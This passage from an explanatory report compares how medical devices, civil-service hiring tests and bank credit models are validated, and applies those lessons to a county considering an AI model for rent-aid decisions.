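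The rent-aid office could similarly agree with its vendor in advance on which tests each kind of update must pass. Without such an agreement, the vendor decides after each update whether the old evidence still applies.

### How many AI devices have clinical evidence

Like UpDoc, many other devices have been cleared without a clinical study. Of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues examined, 505 had a reported study of clinical performance. The documents for 218 stated that there was no such study, and those for the other 180 left this unclear. Of the 505 reported studies, 193 were retrospective, which often means running the software on stored scans whose diagnosis doctors already know. Another 41 were prospective studies without random assignment and 12 were randomised trials, so only about 6% of all the devices had a study that was clearly prospective. The public documents did not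 specify the design of the remaining 259 studies.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) is a later count that used a stricter measure. It looked for registered clinical trials linked to each AI device that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, shortly before UpDoc's clearance, and found them for 34 devices, or 2.5%. Twelve had posted results. Only three trials had a main endpoint that patients would notice directly, such as death, serious illness or a return to hospital. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar proxy.

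The two counts differ partly because the later one required a public registration that the researchers could trace from FDA's documents, so it would miss private company studies and unregistered trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues also did not compare AI devices with devices without AI, so their figures cannot show whether AI devices have less evidence.

Not every device needs a trial that counts deaths. If software is intended only to outline an organ on a scan, comparing its outlines with those drawn by experts may be enough. That comparison is not enough for a buyer who hopes a cleared tool will make patients healthier, because their health depends on what doctors do with the output, which a test on stored scans cannot measure.

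Two studies have examined whether devices with less evidence are recalled more often. In the US, a device recall can mean correcting products in use or removing them from the market. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall records and found that 60 of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of those recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

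*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 903 devices in Windecker and colleagues' sample. The raw figures show a similar pattern.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The threefold difference shrank when Ren and colleagues took other characteristics into account. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. Both estimates were very uncertain, with plausible ranges of 1.2% to 12.7% for the first and 1.6% to 16.8% for the second.

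Whether a product included hardware predicted recalls much more strongly. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but 2.1% of software-only products. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, which may explain part of the stronger link they found. Their largest effect was for publicly traded companies, which had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. These companies may rush products to market, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but they may also sell more units and so hear about more faults.

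The studies make it reasonable to treat missing clinical evidence as a warning sign, but they don't show that clinical studies prevent recalls. They also show that recalls are uncommon. However, a low recall rate is weak evidence of accuracy because a recall happens only after somebody notices a problem. Ren and colleagues found that the most frequently reported problems concerned how people used the devices, including in ways the maker had not expected. Clearance does little to prevent these problems once a device is in a clinic.

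### The case for a proportionate burden

FDA's 1986 memorandum *Premarket Notification Review Program* warns against interpreting equivalence too narrowly or too broadly. Too narrow a reading burdens makers of familiar products with premarket approval for no good reason, while too broad a reading lets devices with new uses or new risks reach patients without adequate control. FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* gives a similar reason for the proposed De Novo rules, which the agency intended partly to spare itself and industry unnecessary expense where lighter controls would give enough assurance.

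This defence has practical merit for software. A prospective trial across several hospitals can take years, and Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want many more such trials, acknowledge that the version under test may be obsolete by the end. UpDoc's history is an example. Requiring every dose calculator to repeat a trial would delay useful products, and doctors would learn little about arithmetic they can already check.

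FDA's clearance letter also gives UpDoc continuing duties: to register and list its device, label it truthfully, report adverse events, investigate and correct faults, and document design changes. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that FDA has monitoring information it does not publish, so a lack of published evidence does not prove that oversight is poor. But without that evidence, hospitals cannot check for themselves whether a device improves care.

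Postmarket duties work best for failures that people can see. A nurse will report a frozen screen the same day. If software misses a small tumour, the scan looks like any other clear scan, and when the tumour turns up months later, few people will trace the error back to the software. In late 2025, FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. It noted that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing clinical settings (Medical Device Network, 2025).

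The lighter burden is therefore easiest to justify when a product closely resembles its predicate and its failures are obvious. UpDoc's calculator closely resembles its predicate, d-Nav, but UpDoc's conversation service has no counterpart there, and a misheard number may look normal in the record.

### What the warrant assumes

Device law can rely on a limited amount of evidence because a device's purpose is fixed, so reviewers know which failures matter. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose until someone gives it one. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA (2024) observed that the large models underlying many products are generally not intended as medical devices. If the limits of a product's intended use are unclear, the agency may struggle to classify it and therefore to decide which requirements apply. FDA published another paper on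 generative AI in August 2026.

UpDoc's calculator also receives only certain kinds of input. However a patient phrases a report, the calculator gets a glucose reading, a dose, a meal or a symptom. The rent-aid model would read whatever applicants upload, including photographs of handwritten letters and bank statements in several languages, and would produce its recommendation without a deterministic calculator. The county could move closer to UpDoc's design by having the model extract income and arrears from each file and ordinary software apply the limits. Caseworkers would still have to judge how close a household is to losing its home.

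FDA also assumes that the maker knows and controls what it sells. Both are harder when, as FDA warned, a product depends on an outside model that changes often and is not itself a medical device. UpDoc at least has a legal duty to control changes to its product, whoever supplies the model.

Finally, the maker remains responsible for the device after the sale. FDA knows which company makes UpDoc, and that company must report serious harm and correct faults. The rent-aid vendor would have no comparable duty under device law, and the company that made its underlying model might not know the county was using it.

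## Civil-service hiring: evidence that a test measures the job

People who validate hiring tests begin with the job, rather than with the maker's stated purpose as device reviewers do, because an employer cares about a test score only for what it indicates about later work. A civil service with 500 applicants for 20 caseworker posts cannot watch them all do the work, so it has to use an hour or two of testing to predict how each would perform over several years. US agencies have written unusually detailed rules about what supports such a prediction, and those rules became the subject of a legal dispute in 2026.

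### From the job to the test

To justify a hiring test under the rule on basic requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations, a federal agency must first do a *job analysis*. This identifies the job's basic duties, the knowledge, skills and abilities those duties require, and the factors that matter in evaluating candidates. The agency must then show that the test is professionally developed and has a rational relationship to performance in the job.

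A job analysis for the county's caseworkers might list reading tenancy papers, calculating income from irregular pay, telephoning landlords and judging how close a household is to losing its home. An exercise with six payslips and a page of rules clearly relates to calculating income. An essay on housing policy might be harder but unrelated to any of these duties.

The rule also bars agencies from setting a minimum educational requirement unless a statute allows it. They can test beginners for the skills of a more senior post only if the entry post is an established step towards that post and the great majority of new staff reach it within a reasonable time.

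None of this binds a county buying software, but the county could easily take the first step, which is to have its caseworkers list their duties. They can do this without a statistician. The list might show that the rent-aid model covers the payslips and tenancy papers but not the call to the landlord, when caseworkers often learn that an eviction is close. Even good evidence from the vendor would then cover only part of the job.

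The "rational relationship" standard sets no numerical threshold. For technical detail, employers have turned to the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), adopted jointly by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice. The Guidelines are meant to prevent discrimination, so they require validity evidence only if an employer's selection process has an *adverse impact* on a race, sex or ethnic group. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women, the ratio is 70%, so the employer has to justify its method. The Guidelines don't require an employer to justify a useless test that affects all groups alike, although a federal agency would still have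 to show a rational relationship.

### Three kinds of validity evidence

*Criterion-related validity* is a measured link between test scores and performance on the job. The county could give new caseworkers a file-reading test, put the scores away, and a year later compare them with the error rate an auditor finds in each person's decisions. Testing current staff is quicker, but they may have learned the tested skill on the job.

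Researchers usually express the link between test scores and job performance as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when there is no linear relationship and 1 when scores track performance perfectly. The Guidelines generally accept a relationship that would arise by chance no more than one time in twenty, and they set no minimum correlation. The correlation needed to pass therefore depends heavily on the size of the study. With 1,000 employees, about 0.06 is enough, though a test that weak is almost worthless. With 30 employees, the correlation has to reach 0.36, so a test with a true correlation of 0.31 would fail about six times in ten. With roughly 80 employees, the same test would pass four times in five. The Guidelines partly address the risk of weak tests passing in large studies by calling for close review of any test with a low correlation and a large adverse impact.

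They also require two precautions that apply directly to AI. First, employers must keep test scores out of the performance judgements they use to check the test. A supervisor who knows that a new hire scored 95 may rate the same work more kindly, just as a caseworker who has already seen a model's recommendation may be swayed to agree with it. Second, employers must guard against results that look good by luck. The best correlation among many tests partly reflects luck, as does the cleanest record among many AI tools. A scoring formula also looks more accurate than it is when it is checked on the same employees whose data set its weights. The remedies are a large sample and *cross-validation*, which means checking the formula on people whose data were not used to build it. Likewise, a vendor that has rewritten a model's instructions until it gets 200 sample files right needs to test them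 on new files to show that they work.

*Content validity* means the test is a representative sample of the work. The exercise with six payslips is an example, especially if candidates use the same rules and forms as the office and have about as much time as a caseworker. The less the setting resembles the job, the more an employer needs other evidence. The Guidelines do not allow employers to rely mainly on content validity for tests of traits such as intelligence, aptitude, common sense or judgement, because someone has to infer the trait from the answers. They also rule it out for skills that employees will learn on the job.

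Employers can justify testing for such traits by showing *construct validity*. Suppose the county wants to hire people with good attention to detail and finds a questionnaire meant to measure it. The county would need evidence that the questionnaire measures attention to detail and that attention to detail leads to better casework. The Guidelines describe this as an "extensive and arduous effort" involving a series of studies, at least one of which normally has to compare scores with job performance.

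AI vendors often make a construct argument with much less evidence. They argue that a model that scores well on a reasoning benchmark reasons well, and that it will therefore decide rent-aid cases well. Each of these inferences needs its own evidence. A shadow trial on the county's files avoids most of this difficulty because it tests the model on a sample of the actual work. The difficulty remains where the model scores a trait such as hardship.

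Evidence that justifies using a test as a pass-or-fail screen may not justify using it to rank everyone who passes. For the rent-aid office, a trial showing that the model spots households over the income limit would not support using it to rank the remaining households by need.

### "It works for other counties"

Suppose the vendor tells the county that 40 other counties use its product, that their directors are delighted and that a respected university helped design it. Under Section 9 of the Guidelines, none of this would count as evidence that the test is valid. The section excludes the general reputation of a test, its author or its publisher. It also excludes promotional literature, usage figures, the testimonials and credentials of sellers, users or consultants, and assumptions based on the test's name. Professional supervision is welcome but does not replace documented evidence.

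If 40 counties had each audited the product and kept it, their decisions would be informative, but a customer count doesn't show how many did an audit. A director sees that the queue is shorter and the summaries are tidy, but rarely hears from a family that was wrongly refused and never appealed. The brochure also leaves out customers who left. If some of the 40 did audit the product, the county should ask to see those audits.

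Section 7 sets the conditions for borrowing a study from another employer or the test's publisher. The original evidence must clearly show that the test is valid. Job analyses must show that people in both jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviours. The study must also examine fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that makes up a significant part of the borrower's labour market. A borrower can do without the fairness evidence for a time if it has no feasible way of gathering its own. It can't rely on the study if other differences are likely to affect validity significantly.

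| Condition for borrowing a hiring study | What the county could ask about the rent-aid model |
|---|---|
| Sound evidence | The full study, including how the other county chose its files, who made the answer key and how many errors there were |
| Similar job | Whether the other county has the same income rules, documents and division of work between model and caseworker |
| Fairness evidence | Separate error rates for the groups that are common among this county's applicants |
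| No other important difference | Whether the model version, instructions and connected tools are the same |

Fairness evidence matters even to a buyer interested only in the total number of errors, because an overall accuracy figure from another county may not hold for the buyer's own mix of files. Suppose the model errs on 1% of files in English and 8% of files with documents in other languages. If 2% of a neighbouring county's files include documents in other languages, the overall error rate there is 1.14%, or 228 wrong decisions in 20,000. If the share in the buyer's county is 20%, the rate is 2.4%, or 480 wrong decisions in 20,000.

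When the office earlier counted half of a neighbour's 2,000 clean files as its own, it relied on a judgement about similarity. These conditions help the office document its support for that judgement. They also leave responsibility with the buyer. The Guidelines say publishers have a professional obligation to provide validity evidence, but they caution employers to confirm when obtaining a test that the evidence exists and that the publisher will provide it.

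They also encourage employers to validate tests together, and require a separate study from a participant only if its circumstances are likely to change the result. This would suit counties well, because ten small offices with similar rules could each contribute 300 files and together pay for one competent study that none could afford alone. A hiring study can remain current for years, until the job or the labour market changes, but the counties would need to review theirs whenever the vendor replaced the model.

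### The dispute over the Guidelines

The Guidelines grew out of the doctrine of *disparate impact*, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that falls more heavily on one group, even if nobody intended it to. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, where the employer required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disadvantaged Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress added disparate impact to Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, in 1991. Employers usually defend their tests by validating them.

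On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office argues that almost every hiring practice affects some group differently, so the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race, which the government may not encourage. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters had done better on a promotion exam. The city had to choose between using the results and risking a disparate-impact claim, or discarding them because of race.

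The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion holds that a disparity matters only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. It considers aptitude tests and similar requirements "presumptively job-related" and would have an employer show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It also objects that a typical employer could not understand the requirements for a complete report, which has 34 essential items for a criterion-related study, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity.

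OPM acted on the opinion in July with an interim final rule that deletes references to the Guidelines from federal personnel regulations. OPM says hiring practices must still be job-related, professionally developed, based on sound job analysis and free of prohibited discrimination. The law firm NT Lakis reports in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* that the rule took effect on 31 July. OPM may still revise or withdraw it after public comment. The two-step justification therefore still applies to federal agencies, but the regulations no longer refer them to a common technical manual for carrying it out.

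The EEOC plans to go further and has listed separate actions to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines and their record-keeping duties (Seyfarth, *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the federal agenda projected final action on the interpretive parts in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and other agencies could keep applying their own versions. By October the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The existing text remains in force until the EEOC completes the process.

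Supporters see the opinion as a return to judging individuals on their ability. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) quotes the Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, as saying the opinion removes a legal weapon used to enforce diversity quotas.

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the professional body for psychologists who study hiring and work, takes the opposite view of what merit requires. In *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025), published six months before the opinion, SIOP argued that without a common framework, "merit" could become whatever an individual manager thinks it is. If the government rescinds the Guidelines, SIOP wants a modernised replacement.

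A group of former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, disputes the opinion's legal reasoning. According to *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they point out that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the employer's motive. They also say the opinion relies on a concurrence in the New Haven case that no other justice joined, and would give employers wide latitude to use AI screening tools without validating them against the job. Husch Blackwell advises employers that the opinion does not amend the statute or bind federal courts, and that applicants and state agencies can still sue.

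Much of this dispute concerns who must prove what in a discrimination case. A buyer needs to know how well a test predicts performance, and a presumption that the test is job-related doesn't change that. The complaint about paperwork is more relevant to a county, which could not complete a 34-item report without hiring someone. The Guidelines already let employers with up to 100 staff keep simpler records, and generally excuse small employers from studying the fairness of their own tests. A small buyer of AI will need a similarly short list, or a shared study.

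### How well good tests predict performance

Even carefully validated tests predict job performance only moderately. For years, the standard figures came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated them in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and found that most were too high.

The reason was a statistical correction. Employers can observe job performance only among the people they hired. If they hired mostly high scorers, the range of scores is narrow and the correlation looks weaker than it would among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier reviewers had applied large adjustments to many studies where the range was barely narrower, particularly studies that tested current employees.

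A correlation is hard to picture, but it has a simple translation. If scores and performance jointly follow a bell curve, the chance that an applicant is above the median on both is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π. Half of all applicants score above the median, so the chance that one of them also performs above the median is twice that:

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

| Selection method | *r*, 1998 estimate | *r*, 2022 estimate | Chance that an above-median scorer is an above-median performer, 2022 |
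|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The earlier figure for cognitive ability implied a 67% chance, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so the revision removed about two-fifths of the apparent advantage over guessing. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers by a fixed standard, now rank highest. Even so, more than a third of candidates who score above average in one will be below-average performers.

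Tests are more useful when an employer can be selective. If it hires only the top tenth of scorers on a test with *r* = 0.31, the average hire will perform about 0.54 standard deviations above the average applicant, or around the 71st percentile. SIOP cites Sackett and colleagues for the claim that well-designed selection raises productivity by 20% to 50%. The gain depends on how many applicants the employer can turn away and how much workers differ. If one standard deviation of performance equals 40% of average output, hiring the top tenth with this test would raise output by about 22%, compared with 10% for hiring the top half.

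Nobody would let software like the rent-aid model decide benefit claims if it were right only 60% of the time. Employers can use a hiring test that weak because it only has to improve the odds of a good hire, and they have many chances to discover a poor choice after the person starts work.

### AI interviews and screening

AI systems now conduct some of these interviews, and two large field experiments from 2025 suggest they can do it well. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters then assessed every applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whom to hire. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days.

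The retention result counts all applicants, so an 18% rise in the number of people starting work would produce about a 17% rise in the number who stayed, even if the new hires were no more likely to stay than before. The experiment is evidence that the AI interviewer gathered information recruiters could use. It does not show that an AI could make the hiring decisions, which people still made, or that the people it interviewed did better work.

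Aka, Palikot and colleagues tested AI closer to the hiring decision in *Better Together*. They randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer post either to ordinary résumé screening or to a process that began with an AI-led structured interview. Candidates who passed either process then had the same final interview, with interviewers who did not know which process they had been through. About 53% of those from the AI process passed the final interview, against 29% of the others. The difference is large, but the final interview itself correlates moderately with job performance, and an AI that predicts interviewers' preferences may also reproduce their errors.

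The missing evidence of criterion-related validity is the correlation between the AI's own scores for applicants and the quality of their work months later, as rated by supervisors who had not seen the scores. An employer that already uses such a tool could collect this evidence at modest cost.

### Probation, supervision and appeal

Because tests leave much uncertain, employers rely on other checks once a person has started. Probation is the most direct, because the employer observes the work instead of predicting it. If the county has ten caseworkers, each decides about 2,000 files a year. A supervisor who checks 300 of a new caseworker's decisions will learn far more about that person's accuracy than from any entrance test.

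Probation justifies relying on an employee only if the employer really examines their work and can end the appointment. Under a 2025 executive order, *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service*, a federal probationary appointment now ends unless the agency certifies that continuing it would advance the public interest. An OPM rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced appeals to an independent board with a limited appeal to OPM itself. This makes it easier to remove someone who performs badly, but harder to correct an agency that judges someone's work unfairly.

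The county could put the model on probation with the same default, so that its role ends on a fixed date unless the office records evidence for keeping it. The office would need to be more cautious than with a person. A new caseworker handles a tenth of the files and usually starts with the simple ones, but a model could take over every file on its first day, so the office would have to limit its share. The probation also has to begin again whenever the vendor installs a new model, whereas a caseworker who passes is still the same person the following year.

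Supervision continues after probation, and with human staff much of it is informal. A caseworker who is unsure about a lodger's income asks a colleague, and a supervisor who hears the same question three times clarifies the rule. A model that misreads the rule will usually produce a confident recommendation without asking anyone. The office therefore has to look for errors by sampling files, and tell caseworkers where to report doubtful recommendations.

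An appeal protects a wrongly refused family by giving them a second decision from someone who did not make the first. That protection weakens if the reviewer begins with the model's summary, because the summary will lack any fact the model missed. A reviewer in the rent-aid office should read the household's own papers first.

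## Credit models: independent challenge and comparison with outcomes

A loan ends in repayment or default, so a bank that has lent to thousands of people can compare its model's predictions with the outcomes. US bank regulators built their guidance on models around this comparison and around criticism of each model by people with no stake in its success.

A credit scoring model uses facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, to estimate the chance that they will default. In a 2007 report to Congress, the US Federal Reserve said that a scoring system only separates people who are more likely to repay from people who are less likely to, since the best-rated borrower might default and the worst-rated might repay.

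### How a bank validates a scoring model

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, describes three components of validation. The first, *conceptual soundness*, concerns the model's design: its assumptions, its data and the judgements its developers made. A reviewer might find that the developers used only loans from years of low unemployment, or that one input is the number of calls from the collections department, which exists only for borrowers who have already fallen behind. A model with that input would do very well in tests but be useless for new applicants. For models whose theory is hard to examine, the regulators suggest measuring which inputs drive the output or comparing the model with others.

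The reviewer also examines the developers' own tests. In an *out-of-sample* test, the developers try the model on borrowers whose records they held back while building it. Careful employers cross-validate hiring tests in the same way. An *out-of-time* test is harder because it uses loans from a later period. The developers might build the model on loans from 2021 to 2023 and test it on loans from 2024, when interest rates and applicants had changed. This is closer to real use, because a bank always uses its model on future applicants.

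*Outcomes analysis*, the second component, compares the model's predictions with what happened. The third, *ongoing monitoring*, continues after launch as customers, products and the economy change. If results fall outside limits set by the bank, the bank may adjust or rebuild the model.

### Ranking power and calibration

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications and approves 6,000. It sorts the borrowers by score into five bands of 1,200 and counts the defaults two years later.

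| Score band | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 12 | 18 | 1.5% |
| Second | 24 | 37 | 3.1% |
| Third | 48 | 70 | 5.8% |
| Fourth | 84 | 127 | 10.6% |
| Lowest | 132 | 198 | 16.5% |
| All | 300 | 450 | 7.5% |

The model ranks borrowers fairly well, since the default rate rises with each lower score band. Lenders often summarise *ranking power* as the chance that a randomly chosen repayer scored better than a randomly chosen defaulter. Here it is about 72%, counting ties within a band as half, compared with 50% for a model that scored borrowers at random.

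*Calibration*, the match between predicted and actual rates, is poor. In every band, 50% more borrowers defaulted than the model predicted. If defaults were unrelated, chance would rarely move the total more than about 33 from the prediction, and the table shows an excess of 150. But defaults are related, because many borrowers can lose their jobs in the same recession. The reviewer therefore has to work out whether the model was wrong from the start or the economy got worse.

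The difference affects where the bank stops lending. Suppose it earns $900 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 13%. It expected to make about $169,000 on the lowest band but lost about $286,000. Multiplying every prediction by 1.5 would have shown that the band would lose money, without changing the order of applicants.

If the rent-aid office let the model decide the files where its confidence is high, the model would need to be well calibrated as well as good at ranking. About 19 in 20 of the recommendations it made with 95% confidence would have to be correct.

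### Regulation B's four-part definition

US law has a definition of a properly validated scoring system, in a rule about discrimination. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes it. Under CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions:

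1. Its data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its developers built it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping down bad debts and operating costs.
3. They developed and validated it by accepted statistical principles and methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as necessary to maintain its predictive ability.

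The definition has a narrow legal purpose. According to CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, a system must meet it before a lender may use age as a predictive factor, and even then the lender may not count old age against an applicant. A lender whose system does not meet the definition may still lend, but the law treats the system as "judgmental" and restricts how it can consider age.

The four conditions are still a good short specification for any buyer, particularly in what they require of a borrowed system. A lender may buy a scoring system or build one from several lenders' pooled data. Once it has enough loans of its own, it must validate the system on them, and a system that fails no longer qualifies for that lender, however well it works elsewhere. Employers, by contrast, may rely on another employer's study if the jobs are similar enough.

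CFPB sets no timetable for revalidation. It suggests checking the delinquency rate in each score band, as in the table above, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble the people on whom the lender validated the system. Lenders often do the second check with a *population stability index*, which is the sum over all bands of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*), where *a* is the band's share of applicants now and *e* is its share at validation. If each of five bands held 20% of applicants at validation and the bands now hold 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, the index is 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. This check needs no outcomes, so the county could run it every month on the mix of files it receives, such as the share from self-employed applicants.

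On 22 April 2026, the CFPB amended Regulation B, leaving the four conditions unchanged but removing the "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact. It stated that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Until then, the official comments warned that neutral factors in a scoring system could be challenged under that test. As with the hiring guidelines, the government has removed a legal reason to validate a system but has not changed the criteria for validity.

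### Effective challenge and the London Whale

A bank's developers and the business unit that ordered their model both want it to go live. To counter that pressure, regulators call for *effective challenge*, which the Federal Reserve defines as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. These reviewers need the expertise to notice the collections calls, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to force a change. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to overlook the problem, and one without standing may report it but be unable to stop the launch.

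JPMorgan Chase had a separate group for reviewing models in January 2012, when its Chief Investment Office was making huge bets on credit derivatives, which pay out according to whether companies default. Other traders called the man placing the bets the "London Whale". The office tracked its *value at risk*, a loss that the portfolio should exceed on only one day in twenty. Under the old model, the office had broken its risk limit. At the end of the month the bank approved a new, flawed model, which halved the office's measured risk from $132 million to $66 million.

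The bank's own task force explained in January 2013 how this happened. The man who built the new model had never built one of this kind, and a trader whose positions it would measure had told him to do it. Staff ran it by copying and pasting between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The review group asked for only limited testing against past results and did not analyse those results enough. It was under pressure to finish, and the task force found some evidence that it had hurried. The office never completed improvements that the group had required as part of its approval.

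The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The traders' positions caused the loss, and a correct model could have prevented it only if managers had acted on the result. But the new figure put the office back under its limit while its positions were still growing.

The review group was formally independent, but it worked for the same firm as the traders, who needed quick approval. Even without finding the faulty formula, the group could have noticed that a model deserves a slower review when it halves the measured risk of a unit in breach of its limit. One failure can't show how often internal challenge works, because nobody outside a bank hears about the models its reviewers stopped. But it does suggest that buyers should ask of any review, whether by insiders or outside auditors, who wanted approval and what the reviewers made them change.

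### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The London Whale's model went live nine months after regulators set out principles that it did not meet. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued these principles in guidance known as SR 11-7. The guidance introduced the three conditions for effective challenge in slightly different words (incentives, competence and influence) and called for a review of every model at least once a year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted the guidance in 2017.

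The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the guidance described above. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The agencies expect the new text to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with unusually many or complex models may need it too. They dropped the annual review and let each bank decide when to validate its models.

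How much validation a model needs now depends largely on its *materiality*, which the agencies base on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business rests on its output. A model that prices a $20 billion mortgage portfolio warrants thorough review, while a bank may do little more than list a model that forecasts demand for branch stationery and watch for changes in how staff use it. Banks should also consider risks that several models share, such as a common data source, which can lead to correlated errors on a smaller scale. An urgent business need can justify using a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

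SR 26-2 is not binding, and the agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of model risk. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly firmer, because its summary says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. A buyer can no longer assume that a regulator would have objected if a bank had not validated a model.

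The Federal Reserve kept the principle that a bank remains responsible for the models it buys. Even if a vendor withholds its code, data or method, the bank should learn how the vendor designed the model and what data it used, have its own staff or an outside party validate the model, and compare its output with outcomes. The bank should also document and evaluate any customisation. The county needs something close to this for its configuration, but it has no validators. The agencies are also consulting on new guidance about third-party risk, and in November they extended the comment period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

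A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which includes large language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The county is considering a product of this kind. The agencies say that a bank's general risk management should guide how it controls these systems. So a bank has detailed guidance on validating a conventional scorecard that it uses to refuse a loan, but not on validating a language model that it uses for the same decision. This may soon affect many borrowers. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that banks may consider extending both kinds of AI to "material financial decisions".

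In April the agencies promised to ask for public comment "in the near future" on how banks use these systems. In June The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned, and it does not seem to have appeared since. Pape (2026) reported in September, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, that state attorneys general want Congress to control the technology more closely.

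The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, is a framework for its examiners to use in reviewing banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. (The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order and applies it to AI generally.) The OCC (2026) bases the level of control on the consequences of failure, how far the bank has handed over the decision and how closely people oversee it. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The framework is tentative about validation. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some model-risk principles "may be instructive", that banks may adapt how independent the review is, and that the framework sets no new expectations for banks.

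State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A small county might find those questions more useful than guidance written for a $30 billion bank.

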